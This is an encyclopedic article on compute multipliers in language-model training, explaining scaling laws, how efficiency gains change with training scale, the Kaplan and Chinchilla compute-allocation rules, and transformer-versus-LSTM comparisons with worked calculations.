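# Compute Multipliers That Change with Training Scale

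## What is a compute multiplier, and what does it mean for it to change with scale?

A compute multiplier measures the size of an improvement in AI training. It is the computation an older training method needs to reach some result, divided by the computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. A multiplier of 2 means that the newer method needs half the computation. Compute multipliers let researchers compare very different changes, such as a new network design and a cleaner set of training texts. Many multipliers change as training runs get larger. They can rise, fall or even drop below 1, so a figure from a small experiment may be badly wrong for a large one.

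### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This first phase is called pre-training. Later phases teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems.

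Training compute, or simply compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the field's rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2×10^20 FLOPs. This rough rule leaves out some of the work a transformer (the standard network design) does to relate tokens to one another, so *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) counts those operations too.

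Loss is the model's average error on text that it did not see in training. For each token the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of language-model designs, lists the best loss it measured at five compute budgets for one baseline, Qwen3.5:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
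|---|---|---|---|
| 1×10^18 | 93 million | 1.48 billion | 3.47 |
| 3×10^18 | 202 million | 2.02 billion | 3.26 |
| 1×10^19 | 407 million | 3.42 billion | 3.03 |
| 3×10^19 | 736 million | 5.81 billion | 2.88 |
| 1×10^20 | 1.21 billion | 12.0 billion | 2.71 |

A loss of 3.47 equals the uncertainty of guessing among about 32 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.71 equals that of guessing among about 15.

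Loss depends a good deal on how a developer divides the compute budget between model size and data. At 10^19 FLOPs, the same baseline reached a loss of 3.21 with 93 million parameters trained on 14.8 billion tokens, compared with 3.03 for the larger model trained on less text. A split is compute-optimal when it gives the lowest loss for the compute spent. The best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with the design. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model cheaply, treats 20 tokens per parameter as optimal, while Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports an optimal range of roughly 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter for its own architecture. That architecture is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the "active" parameters are those that a given token uses.

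Losses from well-split runs fall on a smooth curve, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to it. The usual form is

L = E + A·C^(−α).

E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. A curve through the first, third and fifth rows of the table has E near 1.83 and α near 0.135, and it passes within 0.01 of the other two points. With that exponent, ten times more compute removes about 27 percent of the reducible loss. E is the least certain part of such fits, and Ho and colleagues left it out of most of theirs because they could not estimate it reliably from their data.

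### From a difference in loss to a multiplier

Suppose an old method needs 3×10^20 FLOPs to reach a certain loss (the baseline budget) and a new method needs 1×10^20 (the candidate budget). The compute multiplier is the ratio of the two budgets, which is 3. This measure is useful because a drop of 0.08 in loss means little to anyone who doesn't know how much more compute the old method would need to achieve it.

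The evidence usually comes from ablations, experiments that change one component of a training recipe and measure the effect. Two runs at equal compute give two losses, and the researcher must convert the gap between them into compute. With a scaling law for the baseline this takes one step. If the new method reaches loss L′ with compute C′, solving the law for C gives the compute the baseline would have needed, and dividing by C′ gives

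multiplier = (1/C′) · ((L′ − E)/A)^(−1/α).

The baseline curve from the table above has a loss of 3.03 at 10^19 FLOPs. If some change lowered the loss to 2.95 with the same compute, the baseline would need about 1.7×10^19 FLOPs to reach that loss, so the multiplier would be about 1.7.

Laboratories routinely use this formula under various names. Microsoft AI calls the quantity "efficiency gain", Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls it "compute efficiency", and academic papers often call it "compute-equivalent gain". Some researchers skip the fitted law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) interpolates linearly between the baseline's measured points and extends the slope of the last segment beyond them. If both methods run at the same budgets and the new one is better, its largest run will usually have a lower loss than any baseline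 run. The multiplier at the top of the range, which developers most want to know, therefore usually depends on extrapolating the baseline.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single number with a function of compute. They define the multiplier f(C) so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A quoted multiplier is then one point on this curve. They index the curve by the baseline budget, whereas Microsoft AI and several optimizer papers index it by the candidate budget. In the example above, the multiplier of 3 sits at 3×10^20 under the first convention and at 1×10^20 under the second. The choice of convention hardly matters for a gain of 20 percent, but it moves a hundredfold gain by a factor of 100 along the compute axis.

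### Four shapes

A compute multiplier is scale-invariant if it stays the same as compute grows, and scale-dependent if it changes. A scale-dependent multiplier can rise, fall towards 1, or pass through 1, in which case the better method becomes the worse one. The compute at which the multiplier equals 1 is the crossover point.

Each shape has at least one plausible real case. Gundlach and colleagues found a nearly constant multiplier when they compared a current transformer with a "retro" one that lacks four later refinements, although their models had at most 29 million parameters. In the same experiments, the transformer's multiplier over the LSTM, the leading design before it, grew from 7.9 to 29 as the target loss was lowered. The other two cases come from training data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) mixed documents of random letter strings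 into web text and found that these did less harm as models grew, so removing them helps larger models less. This is the least direct of the four cases because the paper reports the gap in loss, not a multiplier. They also compared raw web text with five filtered versions of it, and the raw text went from the worst of the six to the best as compute rose.

The numbers in the table are invented to show the shapes; the cases are real.

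| Shape | Multiplier at 10^18 | at 10^21 | at 10^24 | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 2 | 2 | Later refinements to the transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| Growing | 2 | 4 | 8 | Transformer over LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| Shrinking towards 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | Removing random strings from web text (Mohri and colleagues) |
| Crossing 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Standard web-text filters (Mohri and colleagues) |

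A method can also start out behind and overtake at larger scale, so it would look like a failure in any small test. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) studies models that take in images without a separate image-processing network, and extrapolates a crossover on the order of 10^22 FLOPs.

### Why one number may not carry over

All four rows of the table give a multiplier of 2 at 10^18 FLOPs, so a developer who tests only at that scale can't tell which row applies. In a run of 10^24 FLOPs, the new method might need an eighth of the old method's compute or twice as much. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one test is enough for a method already known to be scale-invariant, while a scale-dependent method needs tests at many scales.

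Experiments typically use far less compute than the training runs they are meant to inform. The largest budget in the *ArchSpace* table is 10^20 FLOPs, while Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5×10^26 for frontier pre-training, five million times as much. The gap is smaller, but still wide, for developers who experiment on their own models. For one comparison of layouts, Microsoft AI trained models with 365 million to 2.6 billion active parameters; the final model has about 35 billion and was trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main phase. If the comparison used Microsoft AI's normal token ratios for such tests, the final run took roughly a thousand times the compute of the largest model in the comparison, by the 6ND rule. Repeating a run of that size for every proposed change would be too expensive, so developers have to extrapolate somehow.

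Papers still commonly give a multiplier as a single number. In tests on models from 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters, *Puro-2B* found a multiplier of 1.19 over the baseline for a new optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters during training). The report uses that figure to estimate the saving in a longer run, and states that the estimate assumes the gain persists. Microsoft AI trusts its own small experiments less. It writes that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often diminish as compute increases, and it wants evidence at several scales before it adopts a change.

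Estimates of progress across the whole field can also assume that gains are the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In their preferred model, progress multiplies the effective size of models and datasets by a factor that depends on the date but not on the amount of compute. If the true gains depend on scale, some of the estimated progress over time comes from larger training runs.

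### What has to be equal

So far, "the same result" has meant the same loss, but the size of a saving can depend on which text the loss is measured on. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) describes a design that passes each token through its layers more than once. A version with about 700 million parameters needed only 232.8 billion training tokens to match the loss a standard model reached after 400 billion, a token saving of 1.7 times. On individual kinds of text, the saving ranged from 1.4 to 2.1 times. However, the new design executes twice as many layer blocks per token during training. If those blocks account for nearly all of the arithmetic, it used about 16 percent more compute than the standard model to reach the same loss, so its compute multiplier is about 0.86, not 1.7.

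A compute multiplier can also be measured in training time instead of FLOPs. Microsoft AI compared its own layout, which alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary dense ones, against a common alternative that puts experts in every layer. The alternative had a multiplier of 1.03 in FLOPs but 0.82 in training time on Microsoft AI's hardware and software. Reflection AI treats differences under 5 percent as noise in its own experiments. By that standard, the two layouts were equally efficient in FLOPs, but the alternative was clearly worse in training time. Neither measure is always the right one. FLOPs are fairer to new designs, because engineers have had years to speed up the established ones, while time is closer to what a developer pays for. FLOP counts also miss improvements that make the same arithmetic run faster, as Gundlach and colleagues point out.

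One could also hold a benchmark score equal, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly. Scores are closer to what users care about, but they are hard to use on small models. Microsoft AI notes that a multiple-choice test only works on models that can handle multiple-choice questions, an ability that typically appears only at surprisingly large scale. Below that scale, models trained with two different methods may both score at chance, so there is no meaningful multiplier even if one model predicts text much better than the other. Loss changes smoothly at every size, which is the main reason researchers prefer it for small experiments.

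A drawback of that preference is that most of the evidence on scale dependence concerns pre-training loss, which, as Forethought says, no one cares about for its own sake. Reinforcement learning, a later phase in which models learn to reason by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, has probably contributed more to recent abilities than any single change to pre-training. Forethought thinks those gains likely depend strongly on scale too, but knows of no work that gives a clean multiplier curve for them.

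## What makes a multiplier grow, shrink or reverse?

The shape of a multiplier curve follows from the scaling laws of the two methods behind it. Suppose both methods have the same irreducible loss E, which is reasonable if researchers train and test them on the same text. The old method reaches a loss of E + A_old·C^(−α_old) with compute C, and the new one reaches E + A_new·C′^(−α_new) with compute C′. When the two losses are equal, E cancels:

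A_old·C^(−α_old) = A_new·C′^(−α_new).

Solving for C′ and dividing C by the result gives the multiplier M as a function of the baseline budget:

M = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α_new) · C^(1 − α_old/α_new).

Solving for C instead gives the same multiplier as a function of the candidate budget:

M = (A_old/A_new)^(1/α_old) · C′^(α_new/α_old − 1).

If the exponents are equal, compute drops out of both formulas and the multiplier is (A_old/A_new)^(1/α) at every scale. Because α is small, a small reduction in loss gives a large multiplier. With α = 0.1, a method that cuts the reducible loss by 10 percent reduces the compute needed by a factor of (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9. If the exponents differ, the multiplier is a power of compute. It grows with scale if the new method has the larger exponent and shrinks if it has the smaller one.

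Setting C equal to C′ gives the crossover point:

C_x = (A_new/A_old)^(1/(α_new − α_old)).

The multiplier at any baseline budget C is then (C/C_x)^(1 − α_old/α_new). The loss curves of two methods with the same E and different exponents always cross at some budget, though that budget may be too small to matter or too large for anyone to train at.

Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.10, a new one has an exponent of 0.125, and they cross over at 10^16 FLOPs. The multiplier then grows as C^0.2, where C is the baseline budget, or equivalently as C′^0.25, where C′ is the candidate budget.

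| Compute (FLOPs) | Multiplier if this is the baseline budget | Multiplier if this is the candidate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 10^20 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 10^22 | 16 | 32 |
| 10^24 | 40 | 100 |

The new method is worse below the crossover point. It would need about 2.5 times the compute to match an old-method run of 10^14 FLOPs.

For a multiplier to shrink towards 1 but stay above it, the old method must have an extra source of loss that falls faster with compute than the rest. The algebra above can't produce this shape, because a falling power of compute eventually drops below 1. Suppose the extra source adds 10 percent to the old method's reducible loss at 10^18 FLOPs, and that this share falls as C^(−0.1). With α = 0.1, removing the extra source gives a multiplier of 2.6 at 10^18 FLOPs, 1.6 at 10^21 and 1.3 at 10^24.

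### How a small error in an exponent grows

The power of compute in these formulas depends on the ratio of the exponents, so small errors in estimating them can greatly change the forecast multiplier. Suppose two methods both have a true exponent of 0.10 and the new one has a constant multiplier of 2. A developer fits scaling laws to runs of up to 10^20 FLOPs and gets the multiplier right at that budget, but estimates the new method's exponent as 0.11. The developer would then forecast a multiplier of 5 at 10^24 FLOPs. With an estimate of 0.09, the forecast would be 0.8, and the developer would probably drop a method that halves the compute needed for training.

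An error of 0.01 in the scaling exponent is hard to notice in small runs because it changes the reducible loss by less than 5 percent over a hundredfold range of compute, or about 0.05 if the reducible loss is near 1. Tuning the two methods unevenly could cause a drift of that size.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold relative to an LSTM by 2023. To test how sensitive this estimate is to the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents, they changed the gap by 25 percent in either direction. When they held the loss at 10^16 FLOPs to its measured value, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74. When they kept the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. A is the reducible loss that the fitted curve implies at a budget of 1 FLOP, so keeping it fixed also changes the predicted losses at budgets where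 they had measurements, which makes the narrower range the fairer one.

### When the irreducible losses differ

Some design choices change E, although Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a property of the text that should be the same for every model, and use 1.9 throughout. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements showing that a model can predict the next token better when it can look further back. A model that only sees short stretches of text will therefore have a higher E than one that sees long stretches.

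A lower floor makes the multiplier grow even when the exponents are equal. If both methods have α = 0.1 and a reducible loss of 1 at 10^20 FLOPs, but the new method's E is 0.1 lower, the multiplier is 2.9 when the new method uses 10^20 FLOPs, 5.6 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. At 10^30 FLOPs, the new method's loss reaches the old method's floor. From there on, no amount of compute lets the old method catch up, so the multiplier is undefined.

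A higher floor can reverse a gain. Suppose the new method cuts the reducible loss by a fifth but raises the floor, E, by 0.1. Its multiplier is 2.9 at 10^20 FLOPs, the same as in the previous example, but falls to 1 at about 10^23 FLOPs, and above that the old method is better.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

A multiplier can also change with scale because developers follow a rule that suits one range of compute and not another. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that as training compute C increases, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), found that both should grow roughly as C^0.5. They used that finding to train Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models with similar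 compute budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues express this change of rule as a multiplier. They assume that the law fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues is true:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

They use it to calculate the loss of a model sized by Kaplan's rule, and then the compute that would reach the same loss with the best split. Dividing the two budgets gives

M(C) = 1.85×10^(−20) · C · (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512.

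The table shows the formula's value at five budgets and the tokens per parameter that each rule implies. The last column repeats the calculation with constants from Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who reanalyzed the Hoffmann data and got somewhat different values.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Tokens per parameter, Kaplan's rule | Tokens per parameter, best split | Multiplier | Multiplier, refitted constants |
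|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 560 | 16 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10^18 | 67 | 26 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 8 | 40 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 1.0 | 63 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 | 0.12 | 98 | 18 | 7.8 |

As the training budget grows, the multiplier falls to 1 and then rises again. Kaplan's rule matches the best split of compute between parameters and tokens at about 6×10^18 FLOPs. Below that budget it gives models that are too small and trained on too much text, and above it, models that are too large and trained on too little. At 10^24 FLOPs, Kaplan's rule calls for 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, whereas the best split is 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs the gain from switching is at most about 20 percent, so a developer who compared the two in that range would have had little reason to switch.

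No single exponent describes this curve. Under Kaplan's rule, the part of the loss that depends on model size falls as C^(−0.248) and the part that depends on data falls as C^(−0.076). With the best split, both fall as C^(−0.154). The gain looks like an exponent shift only at very large budgets, where almost all the reducible loss under Kaplan's rule comes from too little data. The first formula in this section then applies, and the multiplier grows as C^(1 − 0.0756/0.1536), or about C^0.51. Gundlach and colleagues offer this power law as a shortcut above roughly 10^23 FLOPs. Even at 10^24 it is a poor approximation, giving 9.5 instead of 18, because the part that depends on model size is still 9 percent of the reducible loss.

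The figures for large budgets are also uncertain because the original constants leave a reducible loss of only about 0.22 at 10^24 FLOPs, while the two sets of constants differ by more than 0.12 in E alone. Ho and colleagues separately calculated a compute saving of 2 to 4 times at the scale of the largest models of the time, which matches what the refitted constants give for budgets between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs. All of these figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule, but for many models nobody outside the developer knows which rule it used.

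### Why Kaplan's rule was off

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected its errors one at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. In their starting set-up, the optimal model size for web text grew with training compute C as C^0.84. This exponent is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before they adjusted it to 0.73.

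The exponent fell to 0.71 when the compute count included the model's last layer, which scores every possible next token. Leaving that layer out understates compute by about 10 percent for the largest models and about 90 percent for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues also gave every model the same warmup, the start of training, when the learning rate (the size of each update) rises from near zero. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which for some small models was more than the best total amount of training. Making warmup grow with model size lowered the exponent to 0.60. Choosing the learning rate, the batch size (the amount of text per update) and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50, in line with the result of Hoffmann and colleagues.

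*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embedding parameters out of their parameter counts. Embedding parameters are the tables that turn tokens into the lists of numbers a network works on. They make up half of a model that has about 10 million other parameters, but a negligible share of a very large one. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Hoffmann law for models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used, counted parameters in Kaplan's way, and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

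The two papers disagree about how much each error contributed, but they agree that each one affected small models more than large ones and so tilted the fitted line. Both also reject Hoffmann and colleagues' suggestion that the cause was Kaplan's failure to match the learning rate decay schedule to the length of each run. Correcting this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57 in the experiments of Porian and colleagues.

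The exponent that links loss to compute also depends on such choices. Pearce and Song give it as 0.057 for Kaplan and 0.178 for Chinchilla, and attribute the difference to the same way of counting, the same small models and the missing E term in Kaplan's formula. Exponents from papers that treat E differently should not be combined in the multiplier formulas.

### Does the data or the method set the exponent?

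If all methods share one exponent and one E, every well-tuned improvement has a constant multiplier. Theorists disagree about how far this is true.

In one family of theories, the exponent comes from the data. Michaud and colleagues (2023) model prediction as many separate skills, a few needed constantly and most only rarely. Suppose the k-th most common skill contributes to the loss in proportion to k^(−(1+s)) until it is learned, and a model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the remaining loss is the sum over all the others, which is proportional to n^(−s). A method that learns twice as many skills for the same compute multiplies the remaining loss by 2^(−s) at every scale, which lowers A but leaves the exponent unchanged. To change the exponent, a method would have to change how fast n grows with compute.

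Gundlach and colleagues cite two experimental papers to support the view that exponents depend mainly on the data. Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that exponents changed little between architectures or optimizers. Gundlach and colleagues also list Bahri and colleagues (2024) among the theorists who hold this view.

Newer work tries to derive the exponent from the statistics of language. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, starts from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank. Cagnetta and colleagues call that construction highly stylised and build their own theory on two quantities measured in real text. The first, β, describes how the statistical link between two tokens weakens with their distance n, as n^(−β). With P training tokens, sampling noise of about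 P^(−1/2) hides the weaker links, so a model can use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). The second, γ, describes how the uncertainty about the next token given n tokens of context approaches its limit, as n^(−γ). Together these give a reducible loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

The predicted exponent for training data is 0.185 on TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written stories, and 0.141 on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Small transformers trained on each closely matched these predictions. This is good evidence that data can change the exponent, at least at small scale, but the tests cover only a few tens of tokens of usable context, while current models handle 100,000 or more.

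If the data determines the exponent, selecting data could change it. Sorscher and colleagues (2022) argued that loss can fall exponentially with the amount of data, instead of as a power law, given a good enough measure of which examples to keep. Random text mostly repeats skills a model already has, while an ideal selection would always supply the next skill to learn. The multiplier for such a selection method would grow without limit, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that the differences between real datasets have been much more moderate.

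The evidence that a training method can change the exponent is weaker. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) studied a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. On artificial data meant to resemble language, the exponent for model size was 0.12 with plain gradient descent (the simplest optimizer) and 0.31 with an optimizer that learns weak patterns as fast as strong ones. But gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, while the other optimizer solved the problem exactly. Some of the gap may exist because gradient descent hadn't finished training, a problem that would be worse in larger models.

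Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different simplified model of a language model's output layer. They compared seven optimizers. Within a single run, the loss fell at different rates under plain gradient descent and Adam, the most widely used type of optimizer. But when they chose the best learning rate for each amount of data, both optimizers had an exponent of 0.341. Adam's best learning rate fell as the amount of data grew, so keeping it fixed would have produced a difference in exponents that tuning removes. Since Ramani and Jain set their step sizes mostly by formula, Lee and colleagues' result seems the safer guide for well-tuned methods, although neither paper tested the question on a full language model.

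Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that neither data nor methods change the exponents of current language models. In their account, loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Loss also falls in proportion to 1/width and 1/depth. When width and depth grow together, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3). If N and the amount of training data, D, both grow as the square root of compute, C, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). A method that lowers the coefficient by 10 percent would then have a multiplier of (1/0.9)^6, or about 1.9, at every scale.

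Their formula fits three published families of models well, but they fixed the exponents in advance for most of these fits and left out points from early in training. When they let the exponent for training time vary, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. They present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more verification. It also has to explain why the exponents Gundlach and colleagues found for LSTMs and transformers differ, since both kinds of language model use softmax. One possible reason is that those LSTMs had a single layer, so they could not improve by getting deeper.

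These theories may describe different stages of training. Liu and Gore suggest that the data determine the exponent early on, while a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the one-third law applies once its predictions become confident. Measured exponents are consistent with this. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093 for small transformers and cite 0.092 to 0.106 from Porian and colleagues. The much larger runs of Hoffmann and colleagues gave 0.154, although the tokenizers and data also differed. If Liu and Gore are right, two methods could have different exponents in small runs but the same exponent in large runs, and extrapolating from the small runs would overstate how much the multiplier changes.

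A middle position is that exponents are the same within a broad class of methods but differ between classes. Cagnetta and colleagues expect most deep networks to share an exponent determined by the data, and shallow networks to have a much worse one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that the exponent can depend on whether a network learns its own internal features and on how researchers prepare the data. On this view, most refinements to the transformer would have constant multipliers, and only a rare change of class would have a growing one.

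Results from past models do not settle whether exponents change. Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 statistical models to historical results. The versions that let exponents change explained 88 to 91 percent of the variation in held-out data, while their preferred version, with fixed exponents, explained about 91 percent.

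## How much wider does the gap between transformers and LSTMs grow?

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one token at a time. It stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size set of numbers called its state, and at each token small sub-networks called gates control how much of the state to erase, add to and pass on. A detail from 500 tokens back can help only if it has survived every update since. A transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for each earlier token, and an operation called attention lets every position use any of them directly, so long contexts favour the transformer. Parallel hardware also favours it, because the whole text is known in advance during training and a transformer can process all positions at once, while an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next. A multiplier measured in FLOPs does not include this second advantage.

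### Early comparisons on text and speech

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers and LSTMs on the same web text with contexts of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens early in the context as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens worse. This fits the explanation that the LSTM's fixed-size state is the bottleneck. The comparison doesn't give a compute multiplier because it matched models by parameter count, not training compute.

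Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, compared LSTMs and transformers by compute, but on speech. They trained models on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next ten 10-millisecond slices of sound. The best reducible loss fell with compute as C^(−0.167) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.197) for transformers, so halving it took about 64 times more compute with LSTMs and 34 times more with transformers. LSTMs were better at small sizes, so the transformer's compute multiplier starts below 1 and rises past it with scale.

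Both fits had the same irreducible loss, 0.306. Droppo and Elibol took this as a hint that the irreducible loss depends on the data and not on the model, as the simple multiplier formulas also assume. The study describes a single learning-rate schedule for all its models, which is a weakness because Porian and colleagues later showed for text that settings which suit some model sizes better than others can skew a scaling exponent.

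### The experiment on text

In the most direct test on text, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The LSTMs had a single layer and grew only in width, while the transformers grew in width and depth together. They trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual optimum, so that no run would stop before it reached its most efficient point.

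Both designs received the same tuning effort. For at least four model sizes, the researchers tried five learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1, then searched more finely around the best. They fitted a power law to the best learning rate as a function of width and used it to set the rate at every size. Then they took the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the rest. With rounded coefficients, the two laws are:

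LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a stricter target. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives a multiplier of about 77. Even the 7.9 comes from fitted curves, and the individual training runs gave 5.9 at the same loss.

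Some sources still give older versions of these numbers. Forethought quotes multipliers of 6, 28 and 91 from the first version of the paper, but the current version has 7.9, 29 and 77. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930 for the whole efficiency gain up to 2023, but the current version has 3,360.

The exponents differ by only 0.026, but because both are small, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times more compute with the transformer and about 31,000 times more with the LSTM. Each halving therefore multiplies the gap by 18. In the speech experiment, each halving multiplied the gap by only 1.9, although the exponents differed by slightly more (0.030). The gap grows faster for text because the ratio of the exponents is larger, at 1.39 compared with 1.18 for speech.

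### The same curves give 360 or 3,600

Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3×10^22 FLOPs as the frontier training budget for 2023. How large is the transformer's multiplier at that budget? The formulas from the previous section give two answers. If the LSTM uses 1.3×10^22 FLOPs, so that this is the baseline budget, the multiplier is

(39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) · (1.3×10^22)^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 360.

If the transformer uses 1.3×10^22 FLOPs, so that this is the candidate budget, the multiplier is

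(39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) · (1.3×10^22)^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 3,600.

These are calculations from the rounded coefficients, not figures from the paper. Each exponent could be off by up to 0.0005 because of rounding. With errors in opposite directions, the first answer could range from 220 to 610, and the second from 1,600 to 8,200. The second answer would still be at least seven times the first.

Both answers are correct because they describe different pairs of models. The table, calculated from the same coefficients, shows the compute each design needs to reach four loss values.

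| Target loss | LSTM compute (FLOPs) | Transformer compute (FLOPs) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.30 | 8.5×10^15 | 1.3×10^15 | 6.8 |
| 4.40 | 8.4×10^17 | 3.4×10^16 | 25 |
| 3.21 | 1.3×10^22 | 3.6×10^19 | 360 |
| 2.66 | 4.7×10^25 | 1.3×10^22 | 3,600 |

For a given loss there is only one multiplier. (The first row has 6.8 where the paper has 7.9, a difference that rounding can explain.) Labeling the multiplier with an amount of compute is ambiguous, because each row contains two amounts, whose ratio is the multiplier. An LSTM trained with 1.3×10^22 FLOPs would reach a loss of 3.21, which a transformer could match with 1/360 of the compute. A transformer trained with 1.3×10^22 FLOPs would reach 2.66, and an LSTM would need 3,600 times as much compute to match that.

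Anyone quoting a multiplier therefore has to state the convention behind it. The figure of 360 is how many times less compute a developer needs after replacing a planned LSTM run with a transformer run of equal quality. The figure of 3,600 is how many times more compute an LSTM would need to equal the transformer the developer actually trained. The second is closer to what people usually mean when they ask how much more efficient current methods are than old ones, but it assumes an LSTM run that nobody would have paid for.

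Gundlach and colleagues define the multiplier by the baseline budget, but their numbers for 2023 fit the candidate budget. They attribute a factor of 352 to replacing the LSTM with an early transformer sized by Kaplan's rule and another factor of 3.7 to correcting that rule, for a combined factor of about 1,300. The coefficients they report for their "retro" transformer give a multiplier of about 1,400 at a candidate budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOPs, but only about 234 at a baseline budget of the same size.

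The convention also determines whether the result agrees with other work. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues (2025) that switching to transformers gave a compute multiplier of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOPs. The fitted curves give 49, just inside that range, if the LSTM used that much compute, and about 220 if the transformer did.

### How far the curves reach beyond the data

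By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run took about 3×10^16 FLOPs and the largest transformer run about 2×10^17. On the fitted curves, the multiplier reaches 29 at an LSTM budget of roughly 10^18 FLOPs, so even that figure probably relies on extending the LSTM curve beyond its largest run. A multiplier of 360 requires extending the curve to about 400,000 times the compute of that run, and a multiplier of 3,600 to more than a billion times.

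The total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 when Gundlach and colleagues changed the exponent gap by 25 percent either way, because the extrapolation reaches this far. The rounded coefficients for the transformer and the LSTM alone give nearly the same spread. The LSTM has a reducible loss of 3.36 at 10^16 FLOPs. If its exponent from there on is 0.0735 instead of 0.067, it needs 500 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 1.3×10^22 FLOPs. If the exponent is 0.0605, it needs 39,000 times as much.

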